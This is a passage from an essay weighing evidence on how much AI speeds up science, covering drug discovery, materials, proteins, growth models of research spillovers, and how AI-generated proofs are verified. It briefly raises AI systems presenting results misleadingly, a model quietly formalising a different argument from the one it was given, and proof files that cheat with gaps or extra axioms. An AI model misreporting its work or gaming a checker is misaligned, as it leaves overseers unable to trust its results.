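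McGreivy and his adviser then reviewed 76 papers reporting that AI had beaten a standard method at simulating fluids. Sixty of them compared the AI with a slow or badly matched version of the standard method, including every paper that reported a large speed-up. Published results can therefore mislead even when a computer does all the checking, if the people who stand to gain from a good result also choose what to compare it with. This work produced a great many papers but, as far as McGreivy could tell, did little to speed up physics. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI simulations, replied that AI might do better on more complex industrial problems.

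AI has done much better in weather forecasting. McGreivy says AI forecasts are up to 20 percent more accurate than traditional ones, though at lower resolution. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now uses AI models in its daily work, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI. One recent system produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes on a single chip.

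Weather forecasters can't choose a weak comparison so easily, because every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. They also have decades of careful records to train on. Climate modelling has neither advantage, because its predictions concern decades to come and conditions that no record contains. Stanford HAI reports that it lags behind. Fast progress evidently doesn't require a computer to check the results, as long as they can be checked clearly, quickly and often against real events.

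### Proteins

AlphaFold is the standard example of AI transforming a science. Biologists used to find each protein's shape by experiment, which could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the protein's chemical sequence in minutes. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) reports that a later version also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and small molecules, at least 50 percent better than earlier methods. AlphaFold's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

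AlphaFold does well on all three measures. It has completed a huge number of tasks, biologists have published a great deal with it, and predicting a protein's shape is now an ordinary early step in many projects. But the problem suited AI unusually well. For about 30 years, a competition held every two years had tested predicted protein shapes against ones measured in laboratories, with the same question and scoring for everyone. Channing and Ghosh argue that the competition's clear statement of the problem was the critical contribution. AlphaFold also learned from millions of protein sequences, and most sciences have no comparable data.

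Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target in the body to a lock. AI has become better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials already fit their locks well and fail because they are the wrong locks, as Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* explains. Choosing the right lock requires knowing which proteins cause a disease, which AlphaFold did not reveal.

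To find the right drug target, researchers need to know what happens in a cell when they change one part of it. Stanford HAI reports that measurements of how living systems respond to interventions are much scarcer than genetic sequences. In 2025, several groups released "virtual cell" models meant to predict such responses without a laboratory, but researchers still have to confirm the predictions by experiment.

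People also disagree about whether a correct prediction is a discovery. Channing and Ghosh describe an AI model that predicted the paths of planets with high accuracy, but whose internal picture of the forces looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity. They would call this a technical achievement and perhaps not a scientific one, because science aims at explanations. That seems too strict for AlphaFold, since a biologist who needs a protein's shape can use a correct prediction even if the program doesn't explain it. Explanations matter more when conditions change, because a model without the right one may fail without warning.

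### Materials

Google DeepMind tried to repeat the success with crystals. In 2023, it announced that an AI system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures that should be stable, including 52,000 that might conduct lithium ions in batteries. Channing and Ghosh report that outside researchers have already made 736 of the predicted crystals.

Materials scientists who examined the list were much less impressed. One reply called it "mostly junk", and another "respectfully" suggested that the work "does not report any new materials", according to McGreivy. The second complaint is partly about the word "material". Materials scientists use it for a compound that does something useful, such as storing charge or resisting heat, and predicting that a compound is stable doesn't show that it is useful.

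The system predicted 2.2 million materials. Laboratories have made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. Some of the predictions were therefore right, but we can infer little about the rest because nobody chose the 736 at random. Neither side names a battery or any other product that works better because of the predictions. This could change, since new materials often take decades to reach the market, but by late 2026 the case that AI had transformed the field was weak.

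The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked for the retraction of a paper that had seemed to give direct evidence that AI speeds up materials research in companies, because it had concerns about the integrity of the research. The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a graduate student there, reported large gains, and one admirer called it the best paper so far on AI and scientific discovery. McGreivy had used it as an example in an early draft of his essay.

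Robots may eventually narrow the gap between predicting a material and making it. Stanford HAI describes ChemAgents, a system in which a language model controls a laboratory robot that makes and improves compounds by itself. Such systems can do separate tasks, but they can't yet reliably complete a whole project.

### Medicines

As of October 2026, the United States had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, with a decision due in early 2027. If regulators approve it, people will disagree about whether to call it the first AI drug, because its developer used software that combines machine learning with an older kind of computing, the simulation of molecular physics. The head of the company that makes the software told Hindustan Times that people hadn't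 heard of the drug's origins because "we weren't calling it AI".

Much of the speed-up in drug development so far has come before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, developed the drug ISM001-055 in less than 18 months, at about a tenth of the usual cost. Channing and Ghosh describe it as the first drug designed entirely by AI to get positive results in Phase 2, when doctors first look for signs that a drug works. Insilico Medicine's *Establishing Local R&D Loop in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the company produced 31 drug candidates between 2021 and July 2026.

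The thirty-first is a painkiller that went from selection to its first human dose within four months. The trial had one participant, the company's chief executive, who took three doses over nine days. Pain is a favourable case for fast testing because researchers can measure within hours whether a drug dulls it. Some chronic diseases require years, according to the company's announcement.

There are still few results from patients. In October 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that 40 percent of patients with mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, had responded to the highest dose of another of its drugs. That was two patients out of five, and across several doses, four out of 22 responded. With so few patients, the true response rate at the highest dose could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. The drug might be very good, but the trial was designed mainly to find a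 safe dose.

PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) reports that young companies built around AI get 45 percent of their drugs through Phase 2 trials, compared with 29 percent for all companies, but notes that the data are limited. If the AI companies had tested 20 drugs, for example, they would have had nine successes instead of the about six expected at the average rate, and luck could easily produce that difference.

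The companies might also succeed more often because they choose easier targets. Bruce Booth, an investor in drug companies, counts more than 100 projects worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and expects AI to make the crowding worse. A drug aimed at a target that already works in people is more likely to succeed than one aimed at a new idea, but it adds less to medicine. Success rates can therefore rise even if doctors can't treat any more diseases than before.

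If the improvement is real and every other stage stays the same, the share of drugs that get from their first human trial to approval would rise from 8 percent to about 12 percent. That matches the hopes of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. According to Hindustan Times, he told the Financial Times that AI could also cut the average development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade. This would greatly benefit patients, but progress would still be much slower than in the compressed century that Amodei predicted.

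Investors seem to expect more. In late 2026, they put $5 billion into Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of the AlphaFold team and has not yet tested a medicine in people.

### Work at the bench

Laboratory biology also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as handling cells without contaminating them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI advice helps with these skills. In the summer of 2025, they asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to complete a series of standard laboratory tasks, randomly assigning them to use either AI models or ordinary internet searches.

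Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI (about four people) and 6.6 percent of the group without it (about five) finished the central series of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent, but even that difference could have been chance. The researchers estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

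By then, AI models were already scoring very well on written biology tests. Stanford HAI reports similarly strong results in chemistry, where the best models beat human experts on average across 2,700 questions. These high scores had not led to equally large gains in physical work. The trial's result may not hold for newer models, which might give better advice, or for experts, who may gain more than novices because they know what to ask and already have the manual skills. The trial also measured only completed tasks, since nobody expected beginners to discover anything.

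In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude might still have noticed something that the group had missed. But if the group's account is right, it had already spent much of the time that Claude appeared to save.

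The list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries was short even before this dispute, according to Stanford HAI. Its best examples include hypotheses proposed by Google's AI Co-Scientist, which laboratories have tested successfully in three areas of biomedicine. AI can propose far more hypotheses than scientists can afford to test, and they won't pay to test one without good reason to expect a result.

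### Science as a whole

By a simple count of papers, AI is spreading quickly through science. Stanford HAI counted about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. Such papers now make up nearly 7 percent of the total, up from less than 1 percent in 2010.

The report also found that AI was poor at whole research projects. When answering questions from scientific papers with the help of software tools, the best AI got 39 percent right and experts with doctorates got 84 percent. In astrophysics, leading models scored below 20 percent when trying to reproduce entire published papers. These results go out of date quickly. The report's 17 percent score for data analysis in biology comes from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. It also judged long-standing Erdős conjectures "well beyond current capabilities", but AI solved several within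 months.

Scientists who use AI seem to benefit personally. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations as those who don't. But when scientists adopt AI, the range of topics they study as a group shrinks by about 5 percent, and they engage with each other's work 22 percent less.

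Ambitious scientists may be quicker to take up AI, so AI might not cause the whole difference in output. The narrowing is harder to explain that way, but it makes sense if AI draws people towards questions with plenty of data, which are the ones it can help with. The effect is fairly small, and most of the papers date from before modern chatbots, so it may not hold for systems that can read about any subject. The narrowing also fits McGreivy's account of his own career. He admits that he chose AI first, largely for the salary and prestige, and then looked for a problem to use it on.

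Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI could make science slower. *Could AI slow science?* starts from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by every measure they could find, stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1980s to be about as important as those from the 1910s. The share of Nobel-winning discoveries that had appeared in the previous 20 years fell from 90 percent in 1970 to half in 2015.

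They suspect that the growth in papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers a year. When thousands more appear, readers fall back on the ones that everybody already cites, and are more likely to miss an original idea. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which favours safe projects. If this is right, AI that helps everyone write more papers would make matters worse.

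They also expect AI to add errors. McGreivy cites a list of 648 papers across 30 fields in which researchers let information from the test data leak into an AI model's training, which made the model look better than it was. Researchers wrote more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, but none produced a tool that doctors could use. Mistakes like these can last for years, because reviewers rarely look at a paper's code and many researchers never share it.

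A rival explanation for the slowdown is that the easy discoveries are gone. The standard models of AI research include the same assumption, and if it is right, extra AI researchers would help make up for the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor accept it as a partial explanation at best, because better tools keep opening new fields, such as genetics and computer science, with easy discoveries of their own. Their argument is much stronger if too many papers cause the slowdown than if hard problems do, and the measures they cite can't be used to distinguish the two causes.

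They acknowledge other faults in the measures. One measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. By that test, AlphaFold was not disruptive. They also grant that the evidence for a fall in progress relative to the money and people involved is clearer than the evidence for a fall in progress itself.

AI might also relieve some of the pressure. Several projects already use it to find mistakes in published papers, and Narayanan and Kapoor are building tests for systems that reproduce a paper's results automatically. An AI that reads everything could point a chemist to the one unusual paper among ten thousand, although Narayanan and Kapoor note that existing search tools such as Google Scholar seem to steer readers towards work that is already famous.

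Mathematics may be the first subject in which their argument can be properly tested. Lean catches most of the errors they worry about in other sciences, so the remaining problem is the shortage of attention. The new papers will speed the subject up if mathematicians can pick the useful ideas out of hundreds of machine-written proofs and build on them. Otherwise, mathematicians may end up with many more true statements but few new methods for proving others.

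## Could fast progress in one field pull the others along?

The gap between mathematics and medicine need not last, because an advance in one field can make research in another more productive. Economists call this a spillover. For example, better AI gave biologists AlphaFold, and better chips let AI researchers train larger models. If spillovers are strong enough, a partial singularity could grow into a full one.

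Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat the economy as a network of research sectors. In their model, ideas get harder to find, as is usually assumed, but research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

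### Two slow fields can make a fast pair

To test whether a network accelerates, write down how strongly each field affects every other. Let $X_i$ be the level of technology in field $i$ and $\dot X_i$ the amount it gains each year. Cunningham and colleagues collect the effects in a matrix $M$, whose entries are the elasticities

$$M_{ij} = \frac{d \log \dot X_i}{d \log X_j}$$

The network accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is above 1. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some mix of improvements $v$ satisfies $Mv = \lambda v$. If λ is 1.1, some mix of improvements across the fields raises each field's yearly gains by 1.1 times the percentage by which that field improved. Gains then grow faster than the technology they add to, so progress speeds up. With only one field, this means its elasticity must exceed 1.

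Take AI research and chip design, with made-up numbers:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row describes AI research. Its yearly gains rise by 0.8 percent when AI gets one percent better and by 0.2 percent when chips do. The bottom row gives the same two effects on chip design, 0.3 from AI and 0.4 from chips. Each field would slow down on its own, since 0.8 and 0.4 are both below 1. The eigenvalues of the pair solve

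$$(0.8-\lambda)(0.4-\lambda) = 0.2 \times 0.3$$

and the larger one is 0.92. The fields help each other, but not enough to stop the slowdown. Now raise the cross effects from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.5. The larger eigenvalue becomes 1.09, so the pair accelerates although neither field would alone.

For two fields, there is a quicker test. AI research falls short of 1 by 0.2 and chip design by 0.6, and these shortfalls multiply to 0.12. The pair accelerates if the product of the cross effects is larger than 0.12. That product was 0.06 in the first case, so the pair didn't accelerate, and 0.20 in the second, so it did. Each field has to help the other. If better chips did nothing for AI research, the product would be zero and the pair would never accelerate, however much AI did for chip design.

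Growth can accelerate very slowly when the eigenvalue is just above 1. Suppose AI research grows by 10 percent a year and chip design by 7 percent, with no new researchers or money from outside. With an eigenvalue of 1.09, both growth rates would take about 62 years to double. If AI technology instead started out tripling every year and chip technology roughly doubling, the growth rates would double in less than six years.

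### Which fields get pulled along?

Suppose we add medicine, with an effect of 0.5 on itself, and assume that medical advances do nothing for AI or chips. How fast medicine advances then depends on how much the other fields help it. The table compares a spillover of 0.2 from AI research with no spillover, using the slower starting rates.

| Field | Growth at the start (percent a year) | Growth after 62 years (percent a year) |
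|---|---|---|
| AI research | 10 | 20 |
| Chip design | 7 | 14 |
| Medicine, with a spillover of 0.2 from AI research | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Medicine, with no spillovers | 2.4 | 1.4 |

With the spillover, medicine accelerates with the other two fields, though it stays at about a quarter of the pace of AI research. Without the spillover, medicine slows as its own ideas get harder to find. The largest eigenvalue of the three-field network is 1.09 in both cases, so a network can pass the test even when only some of its fields accelerate, which would be a partial singularity. A full singularity would also require every field to receive enough help from the accelerating group, directly or through other fields.

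Medicine wouldn't gain anything by being useful to AI research. If studies of the brain inspired better algorithms, AI would improve, but medicine would still slow down unless the improved AI helped medical research in turn.

The example also keeps every spillover at a fixed strength, which overstates how much medicine would benefit. AI can help a lot while most drugs fail in trials, but much less once most of them succeed. If the spillover shrinks towards zero, medicine moves from the third row of the table towards the fourth.

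### Money as a link

Fields that share no ideas can still help each other through money. A hospital that uses AI for paperwork pays an AI company, and the company uses the money to buy chips and train a better model. That model might then help a chemist.

Cunningham and colleagues add these financial links to the loop in AI research. Acceleration then requires three terms to add up to more than 1. The first is the AI research loop itself. In the second, better AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data. In the third, the extra output pays for experiments and for running more AI researchers.

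From rough estimates of how much AI has helped researchers, they put the first part at 0.3 to 0.6. Money would therefore have to contribute at least 0.4 to 0.7, and nobody knows whether it does. The calculation also requires five other elasticities, and there is little direct evidence on one of them, how much output rises when AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

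The link looks much stronger inside the AI industry, where companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. A company can buy more chips long before national productivity rises. But investors pay for most of this spending, so it depends on how much they expect AI to earn. The industry also can't outgrow the economy forever. If it spent 1 percent of the world's output and tripled its spending every year, it would be spending all of that output in just over four years.

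Local opposition can also break the link. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### A singularity within six years?

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation of their network, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. Output in the model then becomes infinite within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so something the model leaves out must slow growth by then at the latest.

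Five percent seems very little automation for such a result. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, the same economists explain that if AI automated an equal share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent would be enough. Automating 8 percent would only double the economy's steady growth rate. The effect rises so steeply because the economy reinvests its gains. If every dollar spent on running AI led to another 50 cents to reinvest, and that money was reinvested with the same return, the total, including the original dollar, would be two dollars. At 90 cents the total would be ten dollars, and at a full dollar it would have no limit.

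Which tasks AI takes over also matters. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods and services. Historically, the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere, so extra effort there achieves more.

The 13 percent threshold relies on the assumption that AI's work can make up for a shortage of human work without limit. Suppose AI takes over 13 percent of all tasks and the workforce on those tasks grows a thousandfold. In the model, output becomes about 2.5 times as large, because $1000^{0.13}$ is 2.45, and it keeps rising as more AI workers join. Under Amdahl's law, output could rise by at most 15 percent, because people would still do the other 87 percent of the work at their old pace.

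Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks like this are important, but reply that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. Amdahl's law partly supports this, since the ceiling on output rises from 1.15 times the old level of output with 13 percent of tasks automated to twice that level with 50 percent and ten times with 90 percent. The outcome then depends mostly on how fast AI learns new kinds of work, because an AI that kept improving only at software would not raise the ceiling.

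The simulation is therefore much stronger evidence that links between fields matter than for the six-year figure. The four researchers call the calculation illustrative and say it omits bottlenecks. The simulation also tracks total output, which can shoot up while medicine barely improves if strong sectors can fully make up for weak ones. Anton Korinek, one of the four, did the research at the University of Virginia but has since joined the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with a stake in the answer.

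### From software to chips

Faster progress in software might speed up chip development first, partly because software progress may stall without it. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version, AI ability is $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 increases ability tenfold, but raising $A$ further adds nothing unless $T$ also increases. The real effect may be milder. Researchers might have found algorithms that suit large runs only because their compute was growing, and they could look for other kinds if it stopped growing.

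Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers three feedback loops: AI improving software, AI designing better chips, and AI running the factories that make them. It estimates the probability that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself.

| Loop | Rough r (returns to research effort) | Odds of acceleration alone | Odds together with the loops above it |
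|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, perhaps slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip design | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The estimate for chip design starts with an r of about 5, based on past hardware research. Thinking makes up perhaps 60 percent of that research, and AI can supply only the thinking, which reduces r to 3. But better chips also let developers train more capable models, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements are found first, and lowers it further because experts think today's chip technology is approaching physical limits. Each step is a round guess, but r would still be above 1 if the final figure were twice the true value.

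Forethought combines the loops by adding up their values of r. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip design 0.6, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because their combined r would be 1.3. Adding the values is a special case of the eigenvalue test that applies when all the loops use the same AI workforce and every improvement enlarges it.

Forethought puts the combined odds at 75 percent. If the software and chip design loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would sustain an acceleration would be more than 80 percent, even before adding their strengths together. Forethought's estimate is lower because one fact could weaken both. For instance, if extra intelligence turned out not to help much with research, none of the loops would work well.

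Forethought calls this a rough research note. The odds apply only if AI and robots can already do all the relevant work, and they leave out regulation and any deliberate slowdown. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start, and the odds don't account for how long each trip round a loop takes. For example, a new chip has to be manufactured before anyone can train a model on it.

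### Robots that build robots

A factory near Mount Fuji is a small, early example of the third loop. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) reports that robots there have assembled other robots for the Japanese company FANUC around the clock since 2001. This has not led to runaway growth in the number of robots. The factory automates assembly, but its steel and electricity come from elsewhere, and FANUC makes only as many robots as its customers want.

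If machines did all of this work, including mining and construction, growth could be very fast. Davidson and MacAskill, in a podcast titled *When will AI transform the physical world?*, argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. Forethought's note suggests this is because a second team of researchers may repeat what the first has found, while a second robot factory can make as many robots as the first. Doubling the number of robots therefore doubles the number they can build, which is enough for steady exponential growth. If the robots also get better at building robots, growth accelerates. Scarce materials could slow it, although new methods have more than made up for past shortages.

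Davidson and MacAskill expect this industrial explosion to go through three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots build more robots without human help. In the third, machines build things atom by atom, which no factory can do today. They also discuss industries that double in size every week. At that rate, an industry would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks, compared with ten years if it doubled annually.

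The first phase needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI becomes good enough at giving instructions. Early evidence is discouraging. AI advice gave the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial little measurable help, though an AI that watched each step through a camera might do better than one that answers typed questions.

Robots that build laboratories, telescopes and particle detectors would help subjects held back by experiments more than another improvement in algorithms would. Medicine would benefit less, since its trials would still need years of follow-up.

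### Research or ordinary work?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over ordinary jobs across the economy before it greatly accelerates science. They dispute the order of events in these routes to a full singularity, which all begin with research.

Erdil and Barnett base part of their case on a breakdown of American growth. Output per hour worked rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, privately funded research contributed 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett attribute about the same to public research. Together, the two account for only about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. American employers also spend about 20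 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI that could do any job would create most of its value outside research.

This breakdown is hard to apply to a singularity. New equipment often depends on earlier research; companies could not have bought faster computers if nobody had invented them. Research also contributed little at a time when the number of researchers grew slowly, which is only weak evidence about what a thousandfold increase would do. Erdil and Barnett respond that even if research caused all the productivity growth that labour and equipment don't explain, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output only about half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

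Their other argument is about skills. They looked at 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six. It was enough for only one of the five most important tasks. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most other jobs.

This is quite convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, where almost all the work happens on computers, so it doesn't rule out a partial singularity in that field. Erdil and Barnett doubt that one would happen there for a different reason, a shortage of compute for experiments. They calculate that if compute and researchers replace each other no better than machines and workers do in American factories, a software acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

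Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today. On their view, though, the world might reach a full singularity without going through a partial one first, and people would see the change coming because AI would already have taken over many ordinary jobs.

### How long did earlier technologies take?

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less. Agrawal and colleagues report his estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and equipment combined) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Erdil and Barnett think American research contributes about that much in 20 months. Gains this small from ordinary use of AI would pay for very little extra research.

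But Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the possibility that AI changes how science works, because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. It is therefore some evidence against a strong financial link, but not against spillovers between fields. He made it in 2024, before AI began to settle open problems in mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues disagree and think AI is already changing how the economy produces knowledge. They also expect it to need a lot more investment first, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, including new ways of organising laboratories and training for the scientists who use it.

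Electricity is the classic example of such a technology. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but productivity in American factories did not surge until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings.

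Computers followed a similar course. Businesses began to buy them in the 1950s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth finally picked up in the mid-1990s, then slowed again about ten years later.

AI could spread faster than either. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. AI can also help plan the reorganisation, which an electric motor could not. But the price of motors was only part of what held factories back. Owners also had to be willing to tear down buildings that still worked. Hospitals and drug regulators have at least as much to rebuild, while an AI company can change how it does research by changing its code. Even a lag a quarter as long as electricity's would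 last ten years, longer than Davidson and colleagues' simulation takes to reach infinite output.

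## What can people still check when they cannot follow the research?

If research speeds up before hospitals, regulators and universities can reorganise, people will have to rely on more and more results that they haven't examined properly. This can happen in four ways. AI may produce more results than the available experts can read. Results may come so fast that people act on them before anyone has checked them. A result may be too deep for any human to understand. Or whoever presents it, whether a company or the AI itself, may describe it misleadingly.

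Extra reviewers would help with a backlog of ordinary papers, but they would help little with a proof that none of them can understand. Mathematics has the strongest check of any subject because a computer can verify a proof, however long or strange it is.

### What a proof assistant checks

To prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number, a person would write the numbers as 2m and 2n and notice that they add up to 2(m + n). In a proof assistant such as Lean, every step needs a justification, in this case the definition of "even", the rule for replacing something with its equal, and the distributive law. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or theorems that the kernel has already accepted. It checks line 17 million the same way as line one, whether or not a human could have thought of the step.

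People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who wanted to prove that two natural numbers $a$ and $b$ are equal might ask for a proof that $a - b = 0$. Lean would accept a correct proof of that, but the proof would show only that $a$ is no larger than $b$.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how thorough this checking can be. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions for trusting it. The statement must be the right one, the code must compile, the final theorem must match the statement, and the proof must be valid. Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that the new theorem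 matched it exactly, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

The volunteers also had to rule out cheating. A Lean file can contain the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap in the proof, or an extra axiom that assumes the conclusion. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of his checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He found that all 175,187 modules of the proof compile and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose AI helped find the proof, but dozens of other people also compiled the code.

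People could settle whether 17 million lines had proved the right thing by checking a few lines of human-readable mathematics and the definitions behind them. It helped that the problem was famous, because they had a vetted version to compare the statement with, which they would not have for a theorem that an AI both invents and states.

### Navier–Stokes and its two proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow can break down, and released a written proof and a Lean version. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours on the Lean code, according to International Business Times'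 *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

Valid Lean code doesn't show that the written proof it was based on is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They first gave GPT-6 Astra a simple example. The polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, and they supplied a "proof" that factorised it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. That is wrong, as anyone can see by setting $x$ to 0, which makes the polynomial 1 and the product −1. When they asked the AI to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof, which confirmed the theorem but not the argument they had submitted.

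The written and Lean proofs for Navier–Stokes also differ. One step of the written proof states a bound on a function and its first $m$ derivatives using $m + 4$ derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem requires $m + 5$, so it is weaker. The two proofs also bound the effect of pressure in different ways, using different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

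The mismatch matters because mathematicians often borrow an intermediate result from a paper without needing its main theorem. Anyone who borrowed the sharper estimate from OpenAI's paper would be relying on a claim that Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, and it doesn't prevent a careful expert from comparing a particular paper with its code.

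There is also a dispute about whether the proof answers the right question. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the problem's million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes OpenAI's result as a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Lean can confirm a theorem about fluids under such a force, but mathematicians have to decide whether that is the theorem they wanted. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

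### Too many results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 215 main results had no Lean proof.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from the first. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI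 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Three of the 722 manuscripts were found to be bad, but people had not carefully read the other 719, so the true number could be higher. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean and number theory at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof.

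If each unformalised result took an expert two weeks to referee, 215 experts could check them all in two weeks, but only a handful of people can judge any one of these results, and they have their own work to do. OpenAI had acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review.

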